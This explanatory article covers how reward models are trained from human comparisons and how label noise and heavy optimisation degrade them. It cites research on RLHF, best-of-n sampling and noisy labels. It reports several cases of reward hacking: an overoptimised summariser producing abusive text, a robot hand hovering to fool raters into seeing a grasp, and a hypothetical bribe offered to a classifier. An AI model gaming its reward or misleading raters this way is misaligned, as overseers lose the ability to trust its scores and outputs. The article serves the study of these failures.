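# How noisy human labels and heavy optimisation degrade learned reward models and classifiers

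## From human labels to a score that is optimised

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to give any answer a numerical score. Developers use it in place of people when they train language models because a team of raters can compare tens of thousands of answers, but training may require scores for a million. The full method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), helped to produce assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

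A reward model is built as a classifier, like a spam filter, and has the same problems as any classifier trained on human labels. Raters make mistakes, and the network copies their judgement only roughly. A reward model is also used by a second system that searches for outputs with high scores. The harder that system searches, the more likely it is to find outputs that score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers call the range in which the score rises while true quality falls overoptimisation.

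### A pipeline for rating summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They considered a summary good if it conveyed the post faithfully to a reader who saw nothing else. No formula measures that quality directly. ROUGE, a common automatic metric, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. When raters chose the better of two summaries from the team's baseline models, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

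So the team asked about 80 contractors to compare summaries, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the project. Each rater read a post and two candidate summaries, then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. Some candidates were summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Others came from a model trained to imitate those summaries, or from later versions of the system. The finished dataset held 64,832 comparisons.

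The researchers then built the reward model by taking the imitating model, adding an output layer that produces a single number, and adjusting the network until its numbers predicted the raters' choices. Next they trained another copy of the imitating model, the policy, to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. They could show the new summaries to raters and repeat the process.

Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate them. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly reproduced the pipeline with Pythia models and listed more than 20 implementation details. Their 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model.

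### From choices to scores

A rater's choice only ranks two summaries, and the reward model has to turn many such choices into one scale. The link is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(a) for the score of summary a. The probability that a rater prefers a to b is then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing; Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point at the average score of the human-written summaries. Training lowers the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

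loss = −log P(chosen summary preferred to rejected summary).

If *a* scores 0.5 above *b*, the odds in favour of *a* are exp(0.5), or about 1.6 to 1, which is a probability of 62%. The loss is 0.47 if the rater chooses *a* and 0.97 if the rater chooses *b*. The slope of the loss determines how strongly each label moves the gap. Its size is 0.38 for a vote for *a*, which widens the gap, and 0.62 for a vote for *b*, which narrows it. When 62 raters in 100 choose *a*, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 0.5. The fitted gap is therefore the log odds of raters choosing *a*. A wrong label does the most damage on a clear pair. At a gap of 3, where the formula predicts 95% agreement, one contrary vote adds 3.05 to the loss.

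The formula doesn't account for why raters disagree. In one post in the Reddit data, a bride-to-be dreaded shopping for a dress without her mother and was also having trouble with her bridal party. The first summary mentioned both matters but misstated her doubts, while the second was accurate but left out most of the post. Four raters chose the first and three chose the second, which corresponds to a gap of 0.29. Seven raters who found the summaries almost equally good could split the same way and produce the same gap, so the score doesn't show that these raters were weighing accuracy against coverage.

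### Two ways to apply the score

The simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The starting policy generates n summaries of the same post, the reward model scores them all, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. This requires no further training, but the policy must generate n summaries for every request.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a summary token by token, the reward model scores the whole, and an algorithm (here PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the network so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries, which took about 320 GPU-days for their policy of 6.7 billion parameters. The reward they used was not the raw score alone:

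R = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

Here x is the post and y the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy writes y given x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting policy. The second term penalises summaries that the current policy is much more likely to write than the starting policy was. This discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

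The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy that maximises this reward on average multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The main summarisation runs used β = 0.05. At that value, a score gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring summary by exp(10), or about 22,000. Among raters, the same gap corresponded to a preference of 62 to 38. A training run of limited length may not reach this optimum, but the reward pushes the policy from a mild preference towards near-certainty.

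According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, best-of-n sampling is well suited to experiments on the effects of optimisation because it performs reliably and is simple to analyse mathematically. In WebGPT, an OpenAI system that looked up answers on the web, best-of-64 sampling also produced better answers than the policy trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps in part because 64 attempts visit many more websites than one.

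### How far the policy has moved

Both methods produce outputs that differ from those of the starting policy, and the usual measure of the difference is the KL divergence:

KL = the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], over summaries y that come from the optimised policy π.

KL is named after Kullback and Leibler, who in 1951 used this log ratio to measure how much information a single draw gives for telling two distributions apart. QuantEcon's online lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* gives the definition. KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the optimised policy draws only from a set of summaries that the starting policy would draw from one time in k, and keeps their relative frequencies, the KL is log k.

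For best-of-n sampling the value follows from n alone, in a few steps. Rank everything the starting policy might write by score, and let u be the share that scores below a given summary. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws lies below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. That density is also the ratio π/π₀. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1) log u, and the average of log u for the highest of n draws is −1/n. The result is

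KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL in nats | Same KL as sampling only from the top |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1 in 3 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1 in 6 |
| 512 | 5.2 | 1 in 190 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 370 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 22,000 |

The growth is slow. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 multiplies the work by sixty and adds about 4 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Best-of-16 returns the better answer almost every time, so the true KL is 0.69, while the formula gives 1.8 and keeps growing with n. The derivation above assumes that scores never tie, which is false for a model that often repeats an answer. The formula is close when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws. A sufficient condition is that n²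 times the probability of the likeliest answer stays far below 1. Summaries of several dozen tokens should usually meet this condition for modest n, but at n = 60,000 it fails if any single answer is likelier than about one in several billion, so the last row of the table should be read as an upper bound.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation between methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling. The summarisation project had already shown this pattern, with best-of-512 at 5.2 nats and the two final reinforcement learning policies at 14 and 18. Yet raters found the summaries similar in quality when the two methods achieved the same average score. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the score, and that drift still counts towards the KL. Within one method,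 a larger KL does mean more optimisation.

### Two gaps between the score and what designers want

The score can go wrong at two points. Raters may choose a summary that isn't the better one by the designers' criteria, and the network may then fail to predict which summary raters would choose.

The first gap is between the intended category, here what the researchers considered a good summary, and the human label. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. The category itself is not sharply defined, although agreement among researchers rose to about 95% on pairs they had discussed. Some of the disagreement was due to chance, since taking the majority vote of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still collected only one label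 for most pairs because it preferred to label more comparisons, even if the labels were noisier.

Taking a majority vote does not correct for a preference that raters share but designers don't. OpenAI later acknowledged that raters in an earlier project often gave high marks to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the quality of the trained models reflected this. In response, for the Reddit work, the company gave raters detailed instructions, set up a shared chat room and regularly compared each rater's judgements with the researchers'.

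The second gap is between the human label and the learned score. A reward model has limited capacity and sees few comparisons from a narrow range of summaries, so it learns rules that hold only within that range. To find such rules, Stiennon and colleagues took posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where posters are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the human-written summaries. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher in about two thirds of cases. A likely reason is that most of its training posts concerned relationships, where such questions are appropriate. The larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, made this error in only a quarter of cases. But in another test, it scored a post's title repeated twice above the same title given once in 42% of cases, against 15% for the smaller model. Larger models were still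 more accurate overall. Each doubling of model size added about 1.8 percentage points of accuracy on unseen comparisons, and each doubling of the data added about 1.1.

Fixing one gap does not fix the other. A network that copied the raters perfectly would reproduce their errors, and even if the raters made no errors, the network would still have to guess about summaries unlike any they had judged. The distinction also matters for interpreting experiments. Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large reward model whose scores counted as the truth, and always labelled the answer with the higher true score as the better one. This design removes the first gap, rater error, and measures the second.

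### Passive use and use as a target

On summaries like those it was trained on, the reward model judged about as well as a person. On pairs from the smaller model trained by imitation, the larger reward model agreed with researchers 78% of the time, as often as the raters did. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the reward model scored the original higher about 97% of the time. They also used it to confirm that the very short summaries they had removed from their data were worse than those they had kept. In this kind of passive use, the inputs already exist, nobody chose them for their scores, and they resemble the training examples, so accuracy on unseen comparisons is a fair guide to how well the reward model will do.

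Once the score becomes a target, that guarantee no longer holds, because the inputs are now the ones that score highest. Suppose that one summary in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good one. When the reward model only scores summaries, this flaw would rarely show up, since it affects 0.01% of them. With the same model and the same measured accuracy, best-of-16 sampling returns a bad summary 0.16% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 10% of the time, and best-of-60,000 99.8% of the time.

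Reinforcement learning can have the same result. Raters judged that light optimisation against the reward model improved OpenAI's summaries, but further optimisation made them worse. In one example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old had written a post asking whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. The summary from a policy trained too hard against the reward model begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in abuse.

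This pattern is commonly called Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. The idea goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Later writers have divided the law into four variants by how the breakdown happens. In Goodhart's economy, people can change their behaviour in response to government policy. A reward model can fail without any such response, since in best-of-n sampling the model that generates the outputs stays the same and only the selection of outputs changes.

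## What random label noise does to a trained classifier

Raters sometimes misread an answer, lose concentration or click the wrong button. When these mistakes are unrelated to the details of the example, they produce random label noise. The noise rate is the fraction of labels that are wrong. A classifier trained on these labels can be much more accurate than the labels themselves, but the noise makes its predictions less confident, and it needs more data.

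### Why the top answer survives

A network lowers its training loss by predicting how often each label occurs for inputs of a given kind. Suppose 70% of the labels on cat pictures are "cat" and 30% are "dog". The best prediction for a cat picture is then 70% cat, so the network's top answer is still "cat". The top answer stays correct as long as the correct label is the most frequent one.

With more classes, the correct label can be the most frequent even when nearly all labels are wrong. Suppose that for every correctly labelled picture of a handwritten 3, a dataset has 100 more pictures of 3s with labels chosen at random from the ten digits. About 10 of those 100 labels will be "3" by chance. The correct class then has about 11 labels in 101, and each of the nine wrong classes has about 10.

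Such a small lead only shows up in large samples. With 1,000 clean pictures, "3" gets about 11,000 labels and each other digit gets about 10,000, while the counts typically vary by about 100 by chance. With ten clean pictures, the counts are about 110 and 100 and vary by about 10, so one of the nine wrong digits will often get more labels than "3".

### Image datasets with mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, ran this experiment on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). They kept every clean label, added randomly labelled examples, and measured accuracy on test images with correct labels. The best results at the heaviest dilution were:

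| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels that are wrong | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 89% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 82% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 83% | 70% (correct class among the top five answers) |

Larger networks were more robust to label noise. But even a perceptron, the simplest network tested, reached 40% accuracy on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one, compared with 10% for guessing.

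Many earlier studies replaced clean labels with wrong ones, so their networks saw fewer correct examples as the noise rose. Rolnick and colleagues kept the clean labels and added random ones, which let them separate the effect of losing correct examples from that of gaining wrong ones. They found that the loss did more damage. But networks also needed more clean labels as the noise rose. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Including the random labels, the training set had to grow from about 22,000 examples to 510,000. Data beyond the required amount added little.

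The proposed explanation is that training averages over examples. A network updates its weights after each batch, and within a batch the effects of random labels roughly cancel, while those of the slightly more frequent correct labels add up. Noise therefore weakens the learning signal but does not change its direction. Larger batches and smaller steps helped, as this explanation predicts.

Real mistakes seldom spread evenly over the wrong classes, so the team also tried skewed noise on MNIST, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. They made some wrong digits more common than others, until the most common wrong label was as frequent as the correct one. One set of runs favoured the digits that a network most often confuses with the correct digit, another favoured those it least often confuses with it, and a third ranked the wrong digits in random order. In all three, accuracy stayed close to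 its level under even noise until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one, and then it dropped. Skewing the errors towards confusable digits did slightly less harm than skewing them at random.

Mislabelled images from outside the task did less harm than those from within it. Adding randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different categories, to CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy about half as much, and adding white noise did not lower it. In all these experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the class but not on the individual image, and clean labels always worked better than the same number of noisy ones. Researchers dispute how far the result applies to human feedback, where errors may depend on an answer's content.

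### The limit for K classes

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved how much even noise a classifier can tolerate. Let there be K classes, let e be the noise rate, and let wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. Write p for the probability that class k is correct for a given input, and q for the probability that its noisy label is k. That label can arise because class k is correct and the label survives, or because another class is correct and the error lands on k:

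q = (1 − e)p + [e/(K − 1)](1 − p) = e/(K − 1) + [1 − eK/(K − 1)]p.

This is a straight line in p, and its slope is positive whenever e is below (K − 1)/K. The class with the largest p then also has the largest q, so the most probable noisy label is also the most probable correct one. When e equals (K − 1)/K, the slope is zero and every label is equally likely for every input. For ten classes this limit is 90%, and the MNIST runs at 100 to 1, with 89% wrong labels, were just below it.

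The theorem assumes unlimited data and a classifier whose predicted probabilities converge to the true ones as the data grow. Mathematicians have proved this convergence for some kinds of network under particular training conditions. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce those conditions in their tests, yet accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 fell only slowly until the noise approached 90%. When they changed every wrong label to the next class, the limit fell to 50%, because the wrong labels for each class were then all the same and outnumbered the correct ones above that level.

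Unequal error rates also weaken the guarantee. Priebe and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem by Lugosi for the two-class case. If 10% of one class and 30% of the other are mislabelled, and the classifier doesn't know these rates, its error can be twice the lowest achievable. In close cases, the higher rate of mislabelling can make the classifier's top answer wrong.

### Two answers and a shrinking score gap

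A comparison between two answers has two possible labels, so the limit is a noise rate of one half. Let P be the probability that a careful rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b*, and let each label flip with probability e. A label in favour of *a* arises when the rater prefers *a* and the label stays, or prefers *b* and the label flips:

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P.

Flipping each label with probability e = 0.25 reduces a 90% preference for answer *a* to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 70%. The fitted score gap under the Bradley–Terry model is the log odds of the labels, so answer *a* still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from log 9, about 2.2, to log(7/3), about 0.85.

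| True preference | True gap | Preference in labels with 25% flips | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 74.5% | 1.07 |

When 25% of preference labels are flipped at random, small score gaps halve, while large ones shrink by more than three quarters because no preference in the noisy labels can exceed 75%. Because the shrinkage is uneven, a model that places all answers on one scale can't fit every gap exactly. Suppose *a* truly scores 2.2 above *b*, and *b* scores 2.2 above *c*. The noisy labels for these two pairs imply gaps of 0.85 each, which would put *a* 1.7 above *c*, but the labels for *a* against *c* imply a gap of only 1.07. The fitted scores have to compromise, so they are no longer a simple rescaling of the true ones.

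If the flip rate e exceeds one half, the order of every pair reverses. This reversal cannot be detected from the labels alone, because flipping 25% of one set of preferences produces the same label frequencies as flipping 75% of the opposite set. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026), which estimates flip rates in preference data, therefore treats the rate as identifiable only below one half.

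When fewer than half the labels are flipped at random, the preferred option stays the same, but identifying it takes more labels. If raters prefer *a* 90% of the time, the majority of three labels is right 97% of the time. With 25% of labels flipped, the same reliability takes 21 labels. The increase is less steep for close pairs, where a single label carries little information even without flips. For these pairs, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction flipped, so it is four times as high at 25% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

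Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, derived the same factor, apart from logarithmic terms, as a minimum rate of growth when preferred and rejected examples lie close together in the network's internal representation. Their analysis covers methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They also flipped labels in two datasets of statements about how an AI system would behave. Accuracy held up to a higher noise rate on statements about willingness to make acausal trades, which the model separated well, than on statements about a desire to remove safety precautions, which it separated poorly.

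### How noisy preference data are

Estimates of the noise rate in public preference datasets vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five of these datasets. Cleanlab is a program that uses a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
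| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Im and Li cite estimates of 25–30% label noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons released by Anthropic. *RLTHF* (2025) found that a model disagreed with 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between Reddit summaries. Policies trained after reversing those labels won more often than policies trained on the originals, which suggests that many of the reversed labels had been wrong. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites several earlier works that report noise above 20% in many datasets.

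None of these figures comes from people rechecking a sample of labels. A label can conflict with a model's prediction because the rater made a mistake, because the model is wrong, or because the two answers were so close that reasonable raters would disagree. Close calls alone can produce many conflicts. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation that drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, with no careless raters, and 33.6% of the labels still differed from what they would have been without noise. So even if 39% of labels are flagged, the rate of actual mistakes could be much lower.

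### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by flipping labels themselves. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) did this in four preference datasets and found that the reward models' accuracy was fairly robust to the flips. Their predicted preferences moved towards 50%, as the formula for P′ implies. Predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF were among the quickest to move, possibly because that dataset's labels were already noisy.

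*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) also found that label noise reduced confidence even when accuracy changed little. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A model built on DeBERTa, a relatively small language model, stayed above 61% accuracy with up to 30% of the labels swapped and fell to chance only at 50%. But the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank steadily from the start, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably miss a 10% error rate. At 50%, the labels carried no information, yet the correlation between the scores and answer length had risen from 0.16 to 0.39.

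In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama reward model on HelpSteer2, whose labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a growing share of these labels with random levels and tested the reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two public sets of answer pairs.

| Share of labels replaced | Accuracy on RewardBench | Accuracy on RM-Bench |
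|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The paper's main text describes performance with 25% of labels replaced as equal to that with clean labels, which is true only on RM-Bench. The left column gives the percentage of labels replaced, which is higher than the percentage reversed. Three of the seven levels favour each answer and one is neutral, so a random level reverses a clear preference only three times in seven. Replacing 75% of the labels therefore reverses about 32% of all labels, turns another 11% into ties, and leaves 57% favouring the same answer as before.

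Afsharrad and colleagues also moved labels one level up or down at random, which can weaken a preference or turn it into a tie but cannot reverse it. RewardBench accuracy was 84.6% when they moved every label and ranged from 80.8% to 82.9%, with no steady trend, when they moved fewer. Gaps of two or three points in these tests may therefore be due to chance.

### Memorising wrong labels

With unlimited data, randomly flipping 20% of the labels should leave the order of every pair intact. But random flips sharply reduced accuracy in a small experiment reported in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a network to judge which of two MNIST digits was larger, using 10,000 pairs and 100 passes through the data. With the usual logistic loss, accuracy fell from 89.8% without added flips to 73.9%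 with 20% flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped.

Memorisation is a likely cause. A large network can fit every training label, including the wrong ones, by picking up on quirks of individual examples. It then stops predicting how often each label occurs for inputs of a given kind, and its errors can spread to new inputs that share those quirks. In work summarised by Priebe and colleagues, correct labels dominate the early updates because they push the network's weights in a common direction, and wrong labels dominate later, once the network has fitted most of the correct ones. Stopping training early can therefore help. One proof shows that this works for a simple network at noise rates up to 1/(4(K − 1)), where K is the number of classes. That limit is under 3% for ten classes, though networks often tolerate far more noise in practice.

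The MNIST results at 100 noisy labels per clean label do not seem to depend on the reuse of images. Rolnick and colleagues gave the same images many conflicting labels, which a network cannot memorise, but they got essentially the same results in a smaller test that used new images for the noisy labels. Preference datasets often hold only one label per pair, so a model can memorise the wrong labels, which can hide the noise when it is measured on the training data. *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* estimates the flip rate on comparisons kept out of training because estimates from the training comparisons are too low.

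### Losses that tolerate flips

Nishimori and colleagues reduced the damage by changing the loss. Let z be the score gap in favour of the answer with the correct label, and let ℓ(z) be the loss. A symmetric loss is one for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) equals a constant C. With flip rate e, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − e)ℓ(z) + eℓ(−z) = (1 − 2e)ℓ(z) + eC.

The flips only rescale the clean loss and add a constant, so the same scores minimise both the clean and noisy losses. The logistic loss lacks this property. It grows without limit as a wrong label contradicts a larger gap, so training pushes the network strongly towards fitting that label. The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(z)), never exceeds 1. Neither does the ramp loss, which falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 and is flat on either side.

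On the digit pairs, the ramp loss reached 86.8% accuracy at 20% flips and 70.8% at 40%, well above the logistic loss. The differences were smaller when the team fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter language model on HH-RLHF. At 40% flips, GPT-4o-mini preferred the responses of a model trained with the sigmoid loss to reference responses 82.1% of the time, compared with 79.6% for standard DPO. Symmetric losses recover only the order of the answers, not the size of the gaps between them. A robust loss also cannot restore the information that flips destroy. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a method with the flip rate built into its formula had a relative error of 0.29 at 20% flips and 0.63 at 40%.

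The guarantee for symmetric losses extends to some cases where the two flip rates differ. Suppose the first answer in a pair is better 80% of the time, and labels flip 0% of the time when they favour the first answer and 40% of the time when they favour the second. Because the order of presentation is arbitrary, the answers and their labels can be swapped in a random half of the pairs. The first answer is then better half the time, and labels flip at the same rate in both directions, which is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%.

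This argument requires both flip rates to be below one half and independent of the example. Nishimori and colleagues consider a rater who always prefers GPT-4's answer to GPT-3.5's, whatever their quality. This rater is wrong every time GPT-3.5 gives the better answer, so one of the flip rates is 100% and the guarantee does not apply.

### When noise depends on the example

Raters are more likely to mislabel a close pair than an obvious one. These errors are fairly harmless if the chance of error stays below one half for every pair. Im and Li model them by shrinking every true score gap by the same factor before drawing the labels. The scores still fit on one scale, and the network needs more labels mainly for the pairs that were already close.

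Label errors can do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of input, even if the average noise rate is the same. Suppose raters mislabel 60% of one kind of pair, which makes up 30% of the data, and 10% of the rest. The average is 25%, as in the earlier example, but the most frequent label is wrong for every pair of that kind, and collecting more labels from the same raters would only make the network more confident in the wrong answer. *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and DNN* (2018) found in experiments on image classifiers that trained networks behaved much like a vote among the nearest training examples, so they resisted errors scattered over the inputs and did poorly where errors clustered.

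Pan and colleagues propose one of many methods for correcting noise that varies between examples. It compares each label with those of similar examples and leaves out the most inconsistent labels. It worked best when the share left out roughly matched the noise rate. On HelpSteer with added noise, it reduced the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063, compared with 0.066 for the strongest of 15 other methods. The method relies on correct labels agreeing with their neighbours more than wrong ones do, and Pan and colleagues warn that this may fail if the errors imitate a regular pattern. Human errors may well do so, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistencies in two datasets leaned in particular directions.

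## What a classifier learns when raters err in a consistent way

Random labelling errors usually leave the correct label the most frequent, but systematic errors can make a wrong label the most frequent for some kinds of input. If a classifier can recognise those inputs, more data and better training make it give the wrong label more consistently.

Suppose raters choose the worse answer 40% of the time on one kind of pair and 60% of the time on another, and a classifier follows the majority label for each kind.

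| Labels for each kind | Chance of a wrong majority when raters err 40% of the time | Chance of a wrong majority when raters err 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

Testing a classifier on new labels from the same raters does not reveal that it has learned their consistent errors. In the earlier example, raters mislabel 60% of one kind of pair, which makes up 30% of the data, and 10% of the rest. A classifier that is always correct would match 75% of new labels. One that has learned the raters' usual choice would match 81%, although it is correct only 70% of the time. A developer who keeps the model with the best score on held-out labels would therefore keep the less accurate one.

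### Two decks of cards

An example from an online forum shows the difference between the pattern of errors and their number. Every card in deck A has a 0 on it, and every card in deck B has a 1. Someone swaps a third of the cards between the decks, and a learner then has to predict each card's number.

If the decks are well shuffled, the learner's best guess is always 0 for deck A and always 1 for deck B. On the original decks, these guesses are right every time. Now suppose the swapped cards sit in every third place, so that deck A runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. A learner that keeps track of position will predict a 1 for every third card. It makes no mistakes on the mixed decks, but on the original decks it gets every third card wrong. (The forum version used the order 1, 1, 0 for deck A, which makes two thirds of the cards wrong and lowers accuracy on the original decks to one third.)

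Whether errors are systematic depends partly on the learner. A learner that uses only the deck a card came from cannot fit the pattern in the errors, so it still scores 100% on the original decks, while one that also uses the card's position scores 67%. A more capable model can therefore be less accurate when trained on the same labels.

The pattern matters even more when another system uses the predictions as a target. Suppose that system searches for 1s in the original deck A, which has none. After training on shuffled cards, the learner gives every card in the deck the same one-in-three chance of being a 1, so the search has no basis for choosing one card over another. After training on the patterned deck, it predicts with certainty that every third card is a 1, so the search picks those cards and is wrong each time.

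### Predicting the rater or applying the concept

In a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two systems that could learn to label videos. The first predicts the label a person would give. The second connects descriptions with videos directly, roughly as a person's brain does. Both would label an ordinary video of an apple correctly.

A classifier that accurately predicts human labels can disagree with one that applies the concept of an apple. If a video shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple," a person might accept the offer, so the first classifier may label the video an apple. The second would not, because the video contains no apple. Such videos hardly ever occur by chance, but a powerful search for the input with the highest apple score could find them.

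Christiano expected a search for the simplest program to favour the system that predicts people, and a search for the smallest circuit to favour the one that applies the concept. A likely reason is that a short program can describe a person's reasoning but take a very long time to run it, whereas a small circuit has to reach the answer in few operations. Neural network training is neither kind of search, so we can't tell from this argument what a real reward model learns. Systematic errors in the training data do favour the system that predicts people, because only it can fit the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

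In an early experiment at OpenAI, researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of its recorded attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, where it looked to the raters as if it was holding the ball. Because the raters were fooled, even a reward model that predicted their judgments perfectly would have rewarded the hovering.

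### The dispute over regular human errors

In his 2022 list *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors" (item 20). The best predictor of their ratings therefore predicts the errors too, and gives high scores to the cases that cause them. He concludes that a system that learned human ratings perfectly and maximised them would be lethal.

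Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, started a long argument about this claim. Simplicia points out that networks learn to read handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every clean one, as long as the correct label stays slightly more common than any wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings would cause extinction rather than a similarly small loss of performance. A commenter replied with item 20, and others argued both sides.

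Critics of item 20 stressed that the digit networks stayed accurate even when the noise favoured easily confused digits. Its defenders replied that the correct label was still the most common one in those experiments. Accuracy fell to about 50% when the most common wrong label became as common as the correct one. Item 20 concerns cases in which most raters are wrong, and the experiments suggest that a network would learn the wrong answer in those cases.

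One critic replied that mislabelling a digit often, though less than half the time, is also a regular and easily described error. If networks readily learned such errors, accuracy should have fallen steadily as the errors became more common. But the tests counted only each network's top answer, which can stay correct while the network learns how often each error occurs. If 20% of the 1s were labelled 7, a system that samples its answers from the learned probabilities, as language models usually do, would label a 1 as a 7 a fifth of the time.

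The critic objected that, on this account, accuracy should stay flat until the two labels are equally common, but in one experiment it fell well before that. The most likely reason is a shortage of data, since Rolnick and colleagues found that networks need more clean labels as noise rises. The digit experiments are therefore compatible with item 20, but they don't test its main premise, that raters are predictably wrong about things that matter.

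Another commenter questioned whether 90% accuracy would be reassuring even if it carried over. A powerful system would make very many decisions, and even with a 1% error rate, the chance of getting 1,000 independent decisions all right is about 1 in 23,000. The reply was that a system able to reflect on its decisions might detect one that conflicted with the rest, so its errors need not be independent. Reflection would help less if the system had learned the raters' mistake as part of its goal, because the mistaken decisions would then look consistent with the others.

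### Why language models don't bribe their raters

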